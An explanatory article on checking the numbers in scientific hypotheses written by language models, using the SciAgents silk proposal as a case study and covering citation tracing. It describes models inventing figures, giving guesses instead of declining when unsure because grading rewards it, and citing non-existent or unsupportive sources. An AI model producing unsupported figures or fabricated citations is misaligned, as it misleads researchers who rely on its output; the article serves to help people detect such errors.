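# Checking the numbers in scientific hypotheses written by language models

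## What should support each number in a hypothesis?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) explains that at each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the text. It produces the digits of a measurement in the same way as the words around them. A model may therefore write "1.5 GPa" because a source gives that figure, because it worked the figure out, or because similar sentences tend to contain figures of about that size. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on delegating research to AI, says that models write text that sounds right and have no internal mechanism for verifying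 it. Systems that search the literature and run calculations before they answer have this weakness to a lesser degree, though the same paper points out that they can still misinterpret what they retrieve.

Researchers now use language models to propose hypotheses. A hypothesis here is an untested statement about what will be found. Alkan, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery*, add that it must be worded so that a test could prove it wrong. The simplest method they describe is to ask a model for ideas. More elaborate methods train the model further on past hypotheses, or give several copies different roles, such as scientist and critic. Google's Co-Scientist uses this last method, with agents that generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses, according to King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Other systems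 also help test the hypotheses they propose. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that proposes hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designs the experiments and interprets the results.

The cost of testing hypotheses has not fallen as fast as the cost of generating them. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes this imbalance in physical laboratories, where hypotheses come quickly but high-fidelity experiments remain expensive and few. In mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate answer immediately and at almost no cost, but in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative (Zitnik, 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*). Researchers therefore have to choose which hypotheses to test. *Hakken* (2026) describes a system for predicting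 biomedical discoveries, in which experts picked three hypotheses for laboratory testing from almost 3,000 that the software had already prioritised.

Most choices about which ideas to pursue are based on the text of the proposal. *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that anyone who judges an idea before carrying it out must use stand-ins for its eventual value, such as ratings of novelty and feasibility. Carrying out the idea tests its value more directly, but takes a lot of resources, and the result also depends on the skill of whoever does the work. The numbers in a proposal are part of the information available to the person screening it.

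### Four kinds of figure

A quantitative claim states a value, range or change for a quantity. AI-written proposals often contain several; one for a composite of silk and dandelion pigment includes a tensile strength of 1.5 GPa and a 30% energy saving. The support a number needs depends on its role in the argument. For example, a hypothetical proposal might be to mix copper flakes into nylon so that plastic housings carry heat away from electronics. Thermal conductivity, in watts per metre per kelvin (W/m·K), measures how readily a material lets heat through.

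| Kind of figure | Made-up sentence | Support it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline value | "Unfilled nylon conducts heat at 0.25 W/m·K." | A source that gives this value for this material |
| Predicted value | "With 20% copper flakes by volume, it will conduct 2 W/m·K." | A derivation or a comparable precedent |
| Target value | "We aim for 10 W/m·K in later versions." | A reason to think the value reachable |
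| Experimental setting | "Mix the melt at 250 °C for ten minutes." | A practical justification |

A baseline value describes something that already exists and serves as the proposal's point of comparison. Somebody should have measured it, so a source should exist, and the figure is traceable if that source gives the same value for the quantity described. An error in the baseline also changes any gain calculated from it. The proposal could claim an eightfold gain (2 divided by 0.25), but if the right figure for that grade of nylon were 0.35, the predicted gain would be less than sixfold.

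If an idea is new, no publication can contain its predicted value. The support must instead be either a calculation or simulation that derives the value from stated inputs, or a measurement on something similar, with an argument for why the differences matter little. That argument, once spelled out, is also a rough derivation. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) builds the second kind of support into an idea-writing system, where a predicted rate, exponent or scaling constant must pass a cross-check against papers from the same setting.

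Medicine has unusually explicit rules for targets. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) covers the difference between two treatments that researchers design a clinical trial to detect. It asks investigators to state whether that difference is important or realistic, and to explain the choice with reference to a formal method or earlier research. A target can easily be important without being realistic. If a chip overheats in any housing below 10 W/m·K, reaching that value is important, but this is no evidence that adding copper flakes would be enough to reach it.

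An experimental setting is a choice about procedure, so it should be judged on whether it is suitable, not whether it is true. Nylon 6, a common grade, melts at about 220 °C, so 250 °C is a sensible mixing temperature. The ten minutes could be justified simply by how long the laboratory's mixer takes to spread the flakes evenly.

A proposal's wording does not always make clear whether a number is a prediction or a target, and the two need different support. For example, "a housing with a conductivity of 10 W/m·K" could be either. When the number's role is unclear, it is sensible to ask for the support a prediction would need.

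### Four faults

A number in a proposal is unsupported if it has no derivation and no source that gives it for the same quantity. A reader can check this using the proposal and its references. Four more specific faults are easy to confuse with this one and with each other.

An *invented* number is one the model produced without a source or calculation. The finished text seldom proves that a number was invented. The grading rules in *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark in which models predict the outcomes of experiments, have one flag for an answer that contradicts the supplied materials and another, labelled fabrication, for specific information that a grader can neither find in those materials nor reasonably infer from them. It is right to separate the two, since a statement can lack support and still be true. But the fabrication flag doesn't prove that the model invented the information, because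 it would also apply to a correct value the model had learned elsewhere.

A *misattributed* number is a real figure attached to the wrong material, condition, metric or experiment. Suppose a hypothesis gives a value of 2 W/m·K for one material, but the value was measured on another, nylon filled with graphite. A check that only confirms the value exists would miss the error. This is the central criticism that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) makes of checks on papers written by AI agents.

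*False precision* is stating a number more exactly than the evidence justifies. If the shape of the flakes and the contact between them could raise or lower the thermal conductivity by half, "2.137 W/m·K" has three digits too many, even if 2 is a fair estimate.

A claim is *infeasible* if nobody could achieve it with present knowledge and technology, even with adequate resources. A predicted thermal conductivity of 500 W/m·K for the filled nylon would be infeasible, because copper conducts at about 400 W/m·K and a simple mixture cannot conduct heat better than its best ingredient.

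A number can have one of these faults without the others. An invented figure may be feasible, and a figure copied accurately from a good paper may have more digits than the paper's method could resolve. The faults also need different fixes, because rounding corrects false precision but not a value taken from the wrong material.

Whether a number is supported and whether it is true need separate checks. For example, "copper conducts heat at about 400 W/m·K" is true but unsupported if it has no reference. Citing a handbook would make the number traceable, but it would still give a reader very little reason to believe the prediction of 2 W/m·K, because heat in the filled nylon has to cross plastic between one flake and the next. A missing source is therefore a reason to look further, but even a well-sourced number may not bear on the claim.

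### Can a conjecture do without support?

Some would say that a hypothesis shouldn't have to support its numbers, because they are part of the conjecture and the experiment will test them.

The best-known support for this view comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that theories go beyond existing knowledge by a leap of the imagination and are not the product of any logical operation. Scientists use logic afterwards, to deduce consequences that they can test. Popper also held that a theory with more content is less probable and easier to test, and is better science for that reason. For example, "Copper flakes will give 2 W/m·K, within 10%" fails if the measured value is too high or too low, while almost any favourable result is consistent with "Copper flakes will improve conductivity". On this view, it would be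 perverse to penalise a model for supplying a bold, testable number.

Popper's preference for improbable statements only partly justifies picking a figure at random, because he also wanted those statements to come close to the truth, which a random choice does nothing to ensure. His procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, also has three steps before the empirical test: checking the theory for internal contradictions, examining its logical form, and comparing it with existing theories.

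A hypothesis can also be refutable without a number. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which models must state in advance the result that would reject their proposal, and they note that this result "need not be numerical". A direction is enough if the measurement, the comparison and the contradicting observation are clear. For the nylon, a model could state that the idea is wrong if copper flakes do no better than the same volume of glass flakes. Models seem to do this with little trouble when the format requires it. In an audit of 180 judgements, the judge (itself a language model) preferred one proposal over the other on falsifiability in only 33, and Wang and colleagues interpret the ties as a sign that most proposals met the falsifiability requirement.

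The more serious difficulty is that refuting an unsupported number may not refute the idea behind the hypothesis. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "derivation chain" for the theoretical and practical assumptions that lead from a theory to an observable prediction. If the chain is loose, a failed prediction does not firmly refute the theory. Suppose the laboratory measures 1.4 W/m·K instead of the predicted 2. If the 2 came from a model of heat flow through flakes, the team learns that the model or one of its inputs is wrong. If the 2 had no basis, the result refutes only that number, and the proposer can change it to 1.4 and keep the idea. Scheel and colleagues were writing about psychology, where theories are often vague. The chain is usually tighter in physics or materials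 science, but an invented number has no chain in any field. They also warn that researchers who must name a falsifying value without a theoretical basis may end up testing against arbitrary values. A language model creates a similar problem when it adds a number only to complete a sentence.

Another defence of letting a model speculate starts from hallucination, meaning false or misleading output that a model presents as fact. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), on a system for rediscovering chemistry hypotheses, argues that nobody has yet observed a novel hypothesis to be true, and so "all novel hypotheses come from the class of hallucination". *Genesis* (2024), on a project to automate systems biology, argues more cautiously that some hallucinations are simply wrong but others may be probable new hypotheses that laboratory experiments can test. Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether hallucination could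 provide a steady stream of conjectures for a language model to filter and rank for testing, and called the idea unexplored territory. Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, has since tried a version of it with several cooperating agents. Each design he tested shifted the balance between originality, feasibility, diversity and empirical grounding, and the full system helped mainly where hypotheses had to satisfy strong constraints, including physical ones. These results modestly support letting a model speculate, and suggest that filtering the output matters at least as much.

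The argument in *MOOSE-Chem* also conflates new hypotheses with hallucinations. A new hypothesis is unobserved, but it is a hallucination in the ordinary sense only if somebody presents it as established. The argument applies at most to predicted values, not to known ones such as the conductivity of plain nylon, because a wrong value for a known property opens no new line of research.

A conjectured figure is legitimate when the proposal labels it as one. People act on unlabelled figures before any experiment can correct them, for example by using them to rank ideas. *IdeaScientist* and Wang and colleagues both report that language models acting as judges can respond to style. An exact figure plausibly influences these judges in the same way, because it looks like the result of a calculation.

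The effect size stated in a hypothesis can also determine how many people an experiment recruits. Cook and colleagues note that in a standard two-group trial with a continuous outcome, halving the target difference quadruples the number of participants needed. With the usual settings (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size), each group needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² people, where δ is the target difference and σ is the spread of the outcome between individuals. Detecting a difference of half a σ takes about 63 people per group, and detecting a quarter of a σ takes about 250. If a model writes "half" without evidence and the true difference is a quarter, investigators who recruit 63 people per group have roughly a 70% chance of missing a real effect.

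People also make this mistake. Scheel and colleagues describe psychologists who plan studies around a "medium" effect of half a standard deviation because that is the convention, and Cook and colleagues found that target differences in trial reports often appear to be based on convenience or the research budget. A reader may recognise a conventional default, but a model's figure can look specific to the case even when it isn't.

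Some idea-writing systems already require only that speculative numbers be labelled as such. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. Its instructions require the model to keep expected outcomes explicitly hypothetical and not to invent effect sizes or performance gains. The automatic judge that scores the ideas must not count targets or illustrative numbers as fabricated results. That seems about right for predictions and targets. A label helps much less with a baseline, such as "we guess that nylon conducts at 0.25 W/m·K", because a reader could look up the value.

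## Where do the numbers in an AI-written hypothesis come from?

The proposal for a composite of silk and dandelion pigment came from SciAgents, a system that Ghafarollahi and Buehler (2024, *SciAgents*) built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to write research proposals about materials inspired by biology. They ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are now several generations old, so the proposal is a poor guide to what current models would write. It is still a good case for tracing numbers, because Ghafarollahi and Buehler published their prompts and the full text that the models produced. A reader can see where each figure first appears, which is seldom possible with an AI-written hypothesis.

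### A path made of words

SciAgents starts from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are concepts and whose links are labelled relationships between them. Buehler built this graph in earlier work from about 1,000 papers on biological materials, and the version in SciAgents has 33,159 nodes and 48,753 links. The software looks for a route between two given concepts. The shortest route would pass through only a few others, so the algorithm adds a random amount to the length of each step and makes detours through randomly chosen neighbours. The longer, stranger routes are meant to lead to more original ideas.

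The route between "silk" and "energy-intensive" in the paper's supplement passes through biological materials, novel functionalities, low-temperature processing, multi-scale organization, dandelion, pigments and insects. The main text prints a different route between the same two concepts, but it doesn't include dandelion, so the proposal presumably came from the route in the supplement. That route contains no numbers. The 1,000 papers must have contained many measurements, but none of them reached the later stages by this route.

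Four agents then work in sequence, each a GPT-4 model with its own prompt. The Ontologist defines every concept on the path and explains every link. In the silk run, the only quantities it gives are the three body parts and six legs of an insect. Scientist 1 writes a proposal in seven parts: hypothesis, outcome, mechanisms, design principles, unexpected properties, comparison and novelty. Scientist 2 expands these parts one by one. The Critic reviews the whole document and picks out questions for simulations and experiments.

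### Where the figures enter

The first measurements appear in Scientist 1's draft. It lists a tensile strength of up to 1.5 GPa for the composite, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 GPa for traditional silk, and an energy saving of about 30% in production. Tensile strength is the pulling force per unit of cross-section that a material can bear before it breaks, and one gigapascal (GPa) is a billion newtons per square metre. The draft also lists a processing temperature below 50 °C and a blue colour from light reflected at 450 nanometres.

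Scientist 1's prompt calls for such figures with the sentence "Be as quantitative as possible", and repeats the demand in its descriptions of the outcome and comparison sections. It also calls for logical reasoning, but it doesn't require a reference or a calculation, or mention that a value can be left open.

The 30% saving shows how these instructions work together. The path described insects as "energy-intensive", which the Ontologist interpreted to mean that they spend a lot of metabolic energy on making silk. The prompt requires a hypothesis that uses every concept on the path, so Scientist 1 had to include energy. It wrote about "conventional energy-intensive silk production", which has more to do with factories than with metabolism. The comparison also had to be quantitative, so Scientist 1 had to give a figure for the saving. Later in the proposal, the 30% appears with the words "it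 is estimated", but the document contains no estimate.

Scientist 2's prompt asks for still more numbers, formulas and processing conditions. Most of the figures in this table come from its expansions.

| Kind of figure | Examples from the silk proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline values | Traditional silk: strength 0.5–1.0 GPa, fracture toughness 50–100 J/m², fibrils 10–50 nm wide. Spider silk: stiffness about 10 GPa. Traditional processing: boiling at about 100 °C |
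| Predicted values | Stiffness 5–10 GPa; fracture toughness 100–150 J/m²; up to 80% of strength recovered within 24 hours of damage; colour shift of 10–50 nm for a 10% change in humidity; over 90% of ultraviolet light blocked; bacteria-free zones 10–15 mm wide |
| Predicted in some places, targets in others | Strength up to 1.5 GPa; about 30% less energy; reflected light at 450 nm |
| Experimental settings | Processing below 50 °C; pigment at 0.1–1.0% of the weight; pH 6.5–7.5; simulations of 100–500 nanoseconds |

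Ghafarollahi and Buehler write that this kind of detail enriches the proposal's "scientific depth and accuracy". It may add depth, but the figures could be wrong, because no step in this version of the system checks them against a source.

Some of the other settings look like recall. One of the expansions describes removing the silk's gummy coating with a weak sodium carbonate solution for 30 minutes, then dissolving the fibre in concentrated lithium bromide at 60 °C for four hours. Silk laboratories commonly use this recipe, with the same concentrations, so it was almost certainly in the model's training data.

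But the recipe contradicts the rest of the proposal. It uses a temperature of 60 °C, which is above the 50 °C limit. The carbonate bath is at 90 °C in one section, boiling in another and below 50 °C in a third. According to the comparison section, boiling the silk is what makes traditional processing wasteful. If the new process also boils the silk, it is hard to see where a 30% saving would come from.

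The system's design makes such clashes likely. Scientist 2 expands one section per request, and in this version each agent receives only a filtered part of what the others wrote. A figure can therefore look sensible in its own section but contradict the previous section.

### From "up to 1.5 GPa" to a design target

In its draft, Scientist 1 predicts that the composite might reach a strength of up to 1.5 GPa. Scientist 2 treats this number sometimes as a prediction and sometimes as a target. The expanded outcome is still a strength of up to 1.5 GPa, but the expanded hypothesis includes a test of whether the material "reaches the target of 1.5 GPa", and the expanded design principles include aiming for that strength. Ghafarollahi and Buehler's table summarising those principles omits "up to" and lists "Target tensile strength of 1.5 GPa". Nothing added between the draft and the table gives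 any new reason to believe the number, but someone who saw only the table could easily take it for a specification that an engineer had worked out.

The words "up to" also make the prediction nearly impossible to refute. Taken literally, "up to 1.5 GPa" includes a composite that breaks at 0.8 GPa. Only a result above 1.5 GPa would contradict the claim, and nobody would count that against the idea. A minimum, such as "stronger than pure silk processed in the same way", would be a better test. The proposal plans to compare the composite with control samples of pure silk, so the experiment could still show whether it is stronger.

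Among the proposal's weaknesses, the Critic listed "ambitious targets for mechanical strength and energy efficiency" with no detailed preliminary data behind them, and it recommended pilot studies and a fuller energy analysis. This criticism is fair, and the Critic's prompt had not asked it to check figures. But the same review counts the 30% saving among the proposal's strengths, as if it were established. After the review, the document moves on to priorities for simulation and laboratory work, and no agent revises the numbers.

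### A search for support

The supplement prints the silk run in full, so any source or derivation should be there. For 1.5 GPa, it gives only the explanation, repeated in several sections, that the strength will come from the way silk is organised at several scales and from the reinforcing effect of the pigments. That might be a reason to expect some increase, but it would fit 1.1 GPa or 2 GPa just as well. A derivation would need inputs, such as how much pigment the silk holds and how strongly the two bind, and a rule for calculating strength from them. The proposal mentions two methods that could help, but only as future work: molecular dynamics (which simulates the motion of individual atoms) and finite element analysis (which computes the stresses in a solid by dividing it into small pieces). The 30% has no derivation either, and neither figure has a reference, so both are unsupported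 numbers.

A second run gives a clue about where the numbers came from. Ghafarollahi and Buehler gave the same path to another version of SciAgents, in which the agents share their whole conversation and a manager agent picks the next speaker. This version proposed a quite different material, with a structure inspired by dandelion seeds and pigments of melanin or carotenoids, made by freeze-drying and electrospinning, which uses a high voltage to draw fibres out of a solution. Yet the strength was again up to 1.5 GPa, the energy saving 30%, and the pigment content 0.1 to 1% by weight.

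If the models had worked these figures out from the design, a new design should have changed at least some of them. The energy saving is especially odd, because freeze-drying at −80 °C takes a lot of energy for cooling and maintaining a vacuum. A stiffness range of 5 to 10 GPa also appeared in both runs, but it was the predicted value for the new composite in the first and the baseline value for ordinary silk in the second.

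Two runs are a tiny sample, and they shared a path, a model family and very similar instructions. Both may have drawn on the same real publication. Still, the repetition suggests that the 1.5 GPa and 30% figures depended more on the topic and the wording of the request than on the material.

The paper's other proposals are similar. Ghafarollahi and Buehler tabulate five, on subjects from microfluidic chips to collagen scaffolds, with expected improvements that include 20–30% in heat transfer, 30% in crashworthiness, 25% in stiffness, 50% in tensile strength and 40% in elasticity. These figures are all multiples of five, large enough to be worth pursuing and small enough to be believable. They look more like guesses than the results of five separate calculations, though people round their guesses too, so the rounding doesn't show that a machine produced them.

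None of this means that Ghafarollahi and Buehler misreported anything. They attribute the figures to the model, write that the composite "could" reach 1.5 GPa, and describe the energy saving as projected. The proposal also includes tensile tests to check the strength and a power meter on each processing step to check the energy saving. Most of the predicted values are therefore labelled as conjectures, but the main text states the baseline of 0.5 to 1.0 GPa for traditional silk as fact, without a reference. A reader needs to trace that figure to a source before judging the promised gain. Ghafarollahi and Buehler also claim that their approach leaves hypotheses "solidly rooted in a comprehensive knowledge framework". This can be true only of the concepts, because the numbers didn't come from the graph.

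### Why a model supplies a number it doesn't have

If the figures were not in the graph, they came from the model. This can plausibly happen in at least three ways, and more than one may apply to the same number.

One source is recall of typical values. A model trained on scientific papers has seen many sentences saying that a new composite beats an older material by some margin. If the baseline reaches 1.0 GPa, a prediction of 1.5 looks ordinary, while 1.01 would be too small to matter and 40 would be absurd. A number chosen this way resembles those in published papers but may have nothing to do with dandelion pigment. It is also likely to be optimistic, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so the typical published gain is probably larger than the typical gain in the laboratory.

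Recall works well when the right answer is a standard one. The second silk run and one of the five other proposals both predict a water contact angle above 150°, the usual threshold for calling a surface superhydrophobic. The lithium bromide recipe is another example. Recall doesn't help with a quantity that nobody has measured.

Another source is blending. Training adjusts one large set of shared weights rather than storing each paper as a separate record, so what a model learns about similar things can overlap. For instance, silkworm silk and spider silk appear in nearly identical sentences with different strengths. A model could give one the strength of the other, or write a range wide enough to cover both, which wouldn't describe either silk accurately. The baseline of 0.5 to 1.0 GPa might have arisen this way, and so might the 1.5 GPa, if it came from a strong spider silk. These are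 guesses, but the one about the baseline can be checked against published measurements. A blended figure can be particularly hard to spot because the values it draws on are real.

The third is training that rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, points out that grading with no penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the laboratories that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" however small *p* is. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so guessing scores higher only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

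Artificial Analysis scores models in this second way on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer carries no penalty. The test launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. All but three of the models were then more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rate leaves out questions the model gets right, so a model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and had a rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers and decline the other 16.

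Leading models currently differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at their maximum effort setting. Google's models guess far less. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) reported in October that the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, up from 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The effort settings were not all the same, so small differences mean little, unlike the gap between 4% and 59%.

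Guessing rates can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Developers therefore seem able to reduce guessing, and it does not seem to be an unavoidable result of predicting the next word. But it doesn't disappear as models learn more. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test and still guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer.

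These rates measure how well models recall facts, not how they write hypotheses, so they are most relevant to baseline values, which a model can either recall or not. A predicted value has no answer key, so a 59% rate doesn't mean that 59% of the numbers in a model's hypotheses are invented. AA-Omniscience also lets a model decline to answer, whereas the SciAgents prompt called for a figure. A model that almost always declines quiz questions it can't answer might still fill in a tensile strength when the prompt requires one.

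## How is a number traced to a published source?

The baseline of 0.5 to 1.0 GPa for traditional silk had no reference, but researchers have measured the strength of silk for decades, so a reader can try to trace it to a published source. The source has to match the material and the test conditions as well as the value. The same procedure works for earlier measurements that a proposal uses as precedents, but not for predicted values.

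A checker lists every quantitative claim, writes each one as a record, searches for a source, compares the source with the record field by field, and assigns a verdict. Writing the record before searching helps because someone who starts by searching for "silk 1.0 GPa" will probably find a page with those digits and may not notice what they refer to.

### Writing the record

The list should include comparisons as well as digits. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training AI research agents, includes a grading prompt that similarly requires a citation for any sentence that introduces a number, a comparison or an empirical result. "Significantly stronger than silk" belongs on the list because it implies a strength for silk, a strength for the new material, and a difference large enough to matter.

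One sentence may need several records. The citation-checking prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026) has a model split each claim into separate factual statements while keeping its numbers, comparisons, conditions and qualifiers. Qualifiers are easy to lose, as happened with the "up to" in "up to 1.5 GPa".

For the silk baseline, the record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Tensile strength |
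| Value | 0.5–1.0 |
| Unit | GPa |
| Material | "Traditional silk"; no species given |
| Condition | None given (natural gum on or off, humidity, speed of pulling) |
| Basis of comparison | Baseline for a composite of "up to 1.5 GPa" |
| Source given | None |

The blanks already show that "traditional silk" is ambiguous. It could mean a silkworm's cocoon thread, a finished textile yarn or, less plausibly, spider silk, and these differ in strength.

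The basis of comparison matters most for relative claims. A record for "30% less energy" needs to include which process uses more energy and whether the saving is per kilogram of fibre or per batch. Without those entries, no one could check the figure against a source.

Units can also show that two numbers measure different things. The proposal gives traditional silk a fracture toughness of 50 to 100 J/m², which is energy per unit area of new crack. Silk researchers more often report toughness as the energy a fibre absorbs per unit volume before it breaks, in MJ/m³. Converting one to the other requires further measurements, so most results of a search for "silk toughness" could not support the proposal's value.

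### Claims without digits

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) sorted unsupported quantities in financial summaries by how hard they are to detect. They gave language models 240 passages to summarise and looked for quantities in the summaries that were not in the passages.

| Level | Example | How their software looks for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | Finds a currency marker next to a number |
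| Covert, explicit | "3.3 billion" | Extracts the number and looks for it in the passage |
| Covert, implicit | "revenue increased" | Finds words for trends, states and comparisons, then looks for the same word in the passage |

Two people independently labelled a sample of the summaries. Compared with the labels they agreed on, the software missed 1.1% of the overt cases, 46.6% of the explicit covert ones and 45.7% of the implicit ones. A claim that contains digits can therefore still be hard to catch, although nearly all of the misses among the explicit covert cases came from passages that contained no amounts, which looks like a flaw in this particular detector.

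Agreement between the human checkers is better evidence that implicit claims are intrinsically harder. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it fell from 0.88 for overt cases to 0.66 for explicit covert cases and 0.45 for implicit ones. Checking "USD 1.3 billion" means comparing two strings of characters, but to check "revenue increased", a person has to decide what the sentence implies, over what period and compared with what, and then whether the passage implies the same. The software looks for the same word instead, so it can accept an invented rise in revenue when the passage says that costs increased.

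When a hypothesis implies a quantity without giving its value, the record should name the quantity explicitly. For example, "significantly stronger" becomes "tensile strength, value not given, higher than that of traditional silk". The empty value field reminds the checker to ask how much stronger.

Li and Liu also found a pattern that resembles the repeated figures in the two silk proposals. They further trained a small general-purpose model on financial text, producing two versions. When summarizing 120 passages that contained no amounts, the original model added a currency figure to one summary, while the two retrained versions added one to 116 and 108. The retrained versions often inserted the same values regardless of the passage's topic, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of one version's summaries. An easy extra test for a suspicious number is therefore to rerun the request with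 a different material and check whether the same number appears.

### Searching

The search terms should include the quantity, material and condition, but not the value. Adding "0.5–1.0 GPa" to a search for "tensile strength degummed silkworm silk" favours pages that match the claim over pages that report other measurements.

AI tools can do some of this searching, but they miss a lot. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five tools to find articles mentioning a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. An earlier systematic search by hand had found 102. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. They missed many articles because they lacked access. After one of the researchers signed in to a university library, one tool found 82 articles instead of 42, and another found 79 instead of 15.

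Results also depend on what the index covers. In the same study, a search for the phrase returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full texts. A baseline value is often in a table inside the paper, so a search of abstracts will seldom find it. Many basic measurements of common materials are old, and some older articles are online only as scanned images, which can't be searched as text. A "not found" result should therefore include a note of which sources were searched and which documents could be opened.

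The proposal's references, if it has any, are the place to start, but the one next to a claim may not be the one that supports it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Other claims had support from a source cited elsewhere in the answer, or from a page the system had retrieved but never cited. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instructs human checkers to look for citations in the surrounding text, and to search a source for paraphrases as well as exact words. A paraphrased number may be in different units. For example, a paper may give 0.65 GPa as 650 MPa or, in older work, as grams per denier.

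### Does the cited work exist?

A reader has to check that a source exists before comparing it with the record. Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, giving them plausible titles and the names of real researchers and journals.

The largest study of this is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, who checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references fail to match any known title for innocent reasons, such as typing errors or obscure venues. They therefore took the failure rate from before language models were in wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

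| Collection | Estimated share of references that do not exist |
| --- | --- |
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social science working papers) | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical articles) | 0.27% |

This projects to about 147,000 non-existent references for all of 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider that a lower bound because their matching was lenient.

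These percentages are low partly because they describe finished, submitted papers, whose authors had a chance to remove bad references, so they are a poor guide to a model's raw output. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 20% to 91% of model-generated references were false, depending on the model and the date. An unedited AI-written hypothesis is closer to the output in those experiments than to a submitted paper, although newer models that search before they answer do much better.

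Peer review does not catch every untraceable citation. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) examined the proceedings of four computing conferences. It found no untraceable citations in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers.

A reader can copy their method. Software extracts the reference list and searches for an exact match of each title in several public databases, including Crossref and OpenAlex. This usually leaves five to ten unmatched references per paper, which a person checks by comparing each with its closest match, searching the web, and finally opening the cited volume at the cited pages.

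The last step is worthwhile because a search result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that have no publication behind them and exist only because other papers cite them. Bienz and colleagues found that one cited title belonged to an unfinished document with empty figures, which someone had uploaded to a networking site on the day the citing paper was due.

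Asking a language model whether a reference is real is a bad substitute for looking it up. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with access to online search classified 100 references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model scored 56% by labelling almost every reference fake, including 88% of the valid ones. Later models may well be more accurate, but a database lookup takes little effort and leaves a result that someone else can check.

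### Does the source support the figure?

A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim, and in at least one field this is now much more common than citing a source that doesn't exist. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) had three AI models research open biomedical questions and checked the 4,863 citations they produced. Only 0.7% pointed to a source that didn't exist. Of the rest, 37.4% supported the claim they were attached to, 46.7% supported it partly and 15.9% did not support it. In one case, a model reported that a vaccine's efficacy had stayed at about 91%, which was roughly correct, but the article it cited was a study of eyes.

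A language model made these judgements, and the results vary with the judge. The share of unsupportive citations was 10.6% with a second model as judge, and lower still in a small check by people who were not medical experts. Even at 10.6%, unsupportive citations were about fifteen times as common as non-existent ones.

For numbers, the large middle group is probably the more worrying, because a source that "partly" supports a sentence may support everything in it except the figure. The judges also read mainly titles and abstracts, where many figures do not appear. Somebody tracing a number has to open the full text, find the value in a sentence or table, and read the methods section for the material, treatment and test conditions. If the paper took the value from earlier work, they have to check that work too.

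When every field has been compared, the record gets a verdict:

| Verdict | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Traceable | A source exists and matches every field |
| Partly traceable | A source supports part of the range, or matches only after the reader fills in a blank field |
| Misattributed | The value is real but belongs to another material, condition, metric or experiment |
| Contradicted | Sources for the same quantity, material and condition give a different value |
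| Not found | No source turned up; the entry lists where the search looked |

"Not found" does not mean invented. The value may be in a paper behind a paywall.

### Checking blind

A checker who already knows the claimed value can accept it too easily. A person or a model that has read "0.5 to 1.0 GPa" will look for numbers in that range and may miss others. One defence is to turn the number into a question and give it to a checker who has not seen the answer.

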